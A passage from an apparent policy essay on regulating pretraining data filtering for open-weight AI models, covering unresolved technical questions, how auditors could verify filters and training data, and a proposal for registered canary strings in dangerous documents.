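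A more serious objection is that regulators don't yet know what to require. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and whether filtering one subject can unexpectedly damage another. A mandate could also encourage false confidence. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, already worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, and expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models improve. A narrower mandate, covering weapons instructions in models that a company plans to publish, would be easier to defend than a general duty to remove dangerous biology.

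Audits of filters would reduce false confidence if auditors tested models as well as documents. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about a subject, which only approximates the text that makes a model more capable. Auditors would need to train or inspect small comparison models, which adds cost, and to confirm that the company used the dataset it showed them. Hausenloy and colleagues describe proof-of-training-data, an emerging technique for checking which datasets a developer used. Until it is reliable, an audit would depend partly on the company's records.

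Data producers could make filtering easier by putting identifying codes, called canary strings, in dangerous documents. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that producers register these codes with a regulator, which would privately tell developers what to exclude. A pretraining team would then not have to decide for itself whether a marked paper was too dangerous. But the scheme would miss the many papers already online without codes, and anyone who obtained the list of codes could use it to find the most dangerous papers.
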